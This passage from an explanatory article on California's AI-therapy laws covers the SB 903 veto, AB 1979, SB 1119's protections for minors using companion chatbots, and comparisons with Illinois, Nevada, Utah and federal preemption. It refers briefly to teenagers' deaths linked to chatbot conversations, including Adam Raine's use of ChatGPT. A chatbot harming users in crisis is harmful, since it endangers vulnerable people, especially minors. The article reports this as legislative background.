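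SB 690, which changed the state's privacy statutes, is probably not relevant here. It ended private lawsuits under the "pen register" and "trap and trace" provisions of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, according to WilmerHale. Those provisions concern devices that log where communications come from and go to. The requirement to get consent before recording what people say is in a different part of the Act.

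If a client refuses, no AI-specific rule stops the therapist from ending the sessions, though professional duties still forbid abandoning a patient mid-treatment. SB 903 would have protected only whatever rights to care the client already had, so the loss is smaller than it may seem.

#### Confidentiality

Patients' confidentiality may be better protected than it would have been under SB 903 alone. SB 903's clause on therapy data would have added little to existing law, whereas AB 1979 brings health care chatbots under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act. The 2022 law on mental health apps covers only apps that market themselves as facilitating mental health services. AB 1979 makes it harder for companies to use that condition to avoid confidentiality rules, although a chatbot sold purely as a friend may still fall outside both laws.

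### Minors and companion chatbots

On 10 September, three weeks before the veto, Newsom signed SB 1119, which bears more directly on the deaths legislators had heard about. It adds protections for minors who use companion chatbots and requires operators to undergo independent child safety audits. According to WilmerHale, a child who suffers "an actual harm" from a violation can sue, and a parent or guardian can sue on the child's behalf.

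Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer were both teenagers. SB 903 would probably not have covered Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, but SB 1119 depends on whether the product is a companion chatbot and the user is a minor, which is easier to prove than whether a conversation counts as treatment. An audit might also find a dangerous pattern before a child is hurt, whereas a licensing board usually acts on a complaint.

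The law does not protect adults. A 30-year-old in crisis who confides in the same chatbot gets the notices and suicide protocol that SB 243 requires, but no professional has to review what the chatbot tells her.

### Other states and the federal government

The veto leaves California with weaker rules on AI therapy than some states that acted earlier. Illinois, for example, prohibits offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Padilla copied that rule in January but dropped it in June.

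Nevada's Assembly Bill 406, which took effect in July 2025, is closer to SB 903's final text. It bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care or calling it a therapist. It also bars them from offering a system specifically programmed to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The civil penalty is up to $15,000 per violation, while SB 903 set no fine. Nevada's wording largely avoids Newsom's complaint about general-purpose systems, because a chatbot built to answer all kinds of questions has not been specifically programmed to treat anyone.

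Utah's House Bill 452, also from 2025, lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires them to tell users that they are talking to AI. It also restricts selling users' health information and advertising to them during conversations. After the veto, California's approach is closer to Utah's than to Illinois's. California mostly regulates what companies disclose and which titles they use, though AB 1979 limits AI that takes over a licensed clinician's work.

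Federal policy could weaken all of these laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also called for a proposed federal law to override state rules that conflict with his administration's AI policy, with an exception for child safety. In late September, while Newsom was still deciding on California's AI bills, executives of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal policy of letting the industry regulate itself, according to WilmerHale.

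An executive order cannot override a state statute. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. If Congress kept the exception for child safety, laws such as SB 1119 would have some protection, but Nevada's ban on AI therapists would be more exposed because it also covers adults. States could best defend rules like AB 1979's duty to preserve clinicians' judgment, because those rules govern the work of health facilities and licensed professionals, which states have regulated for more than a century.
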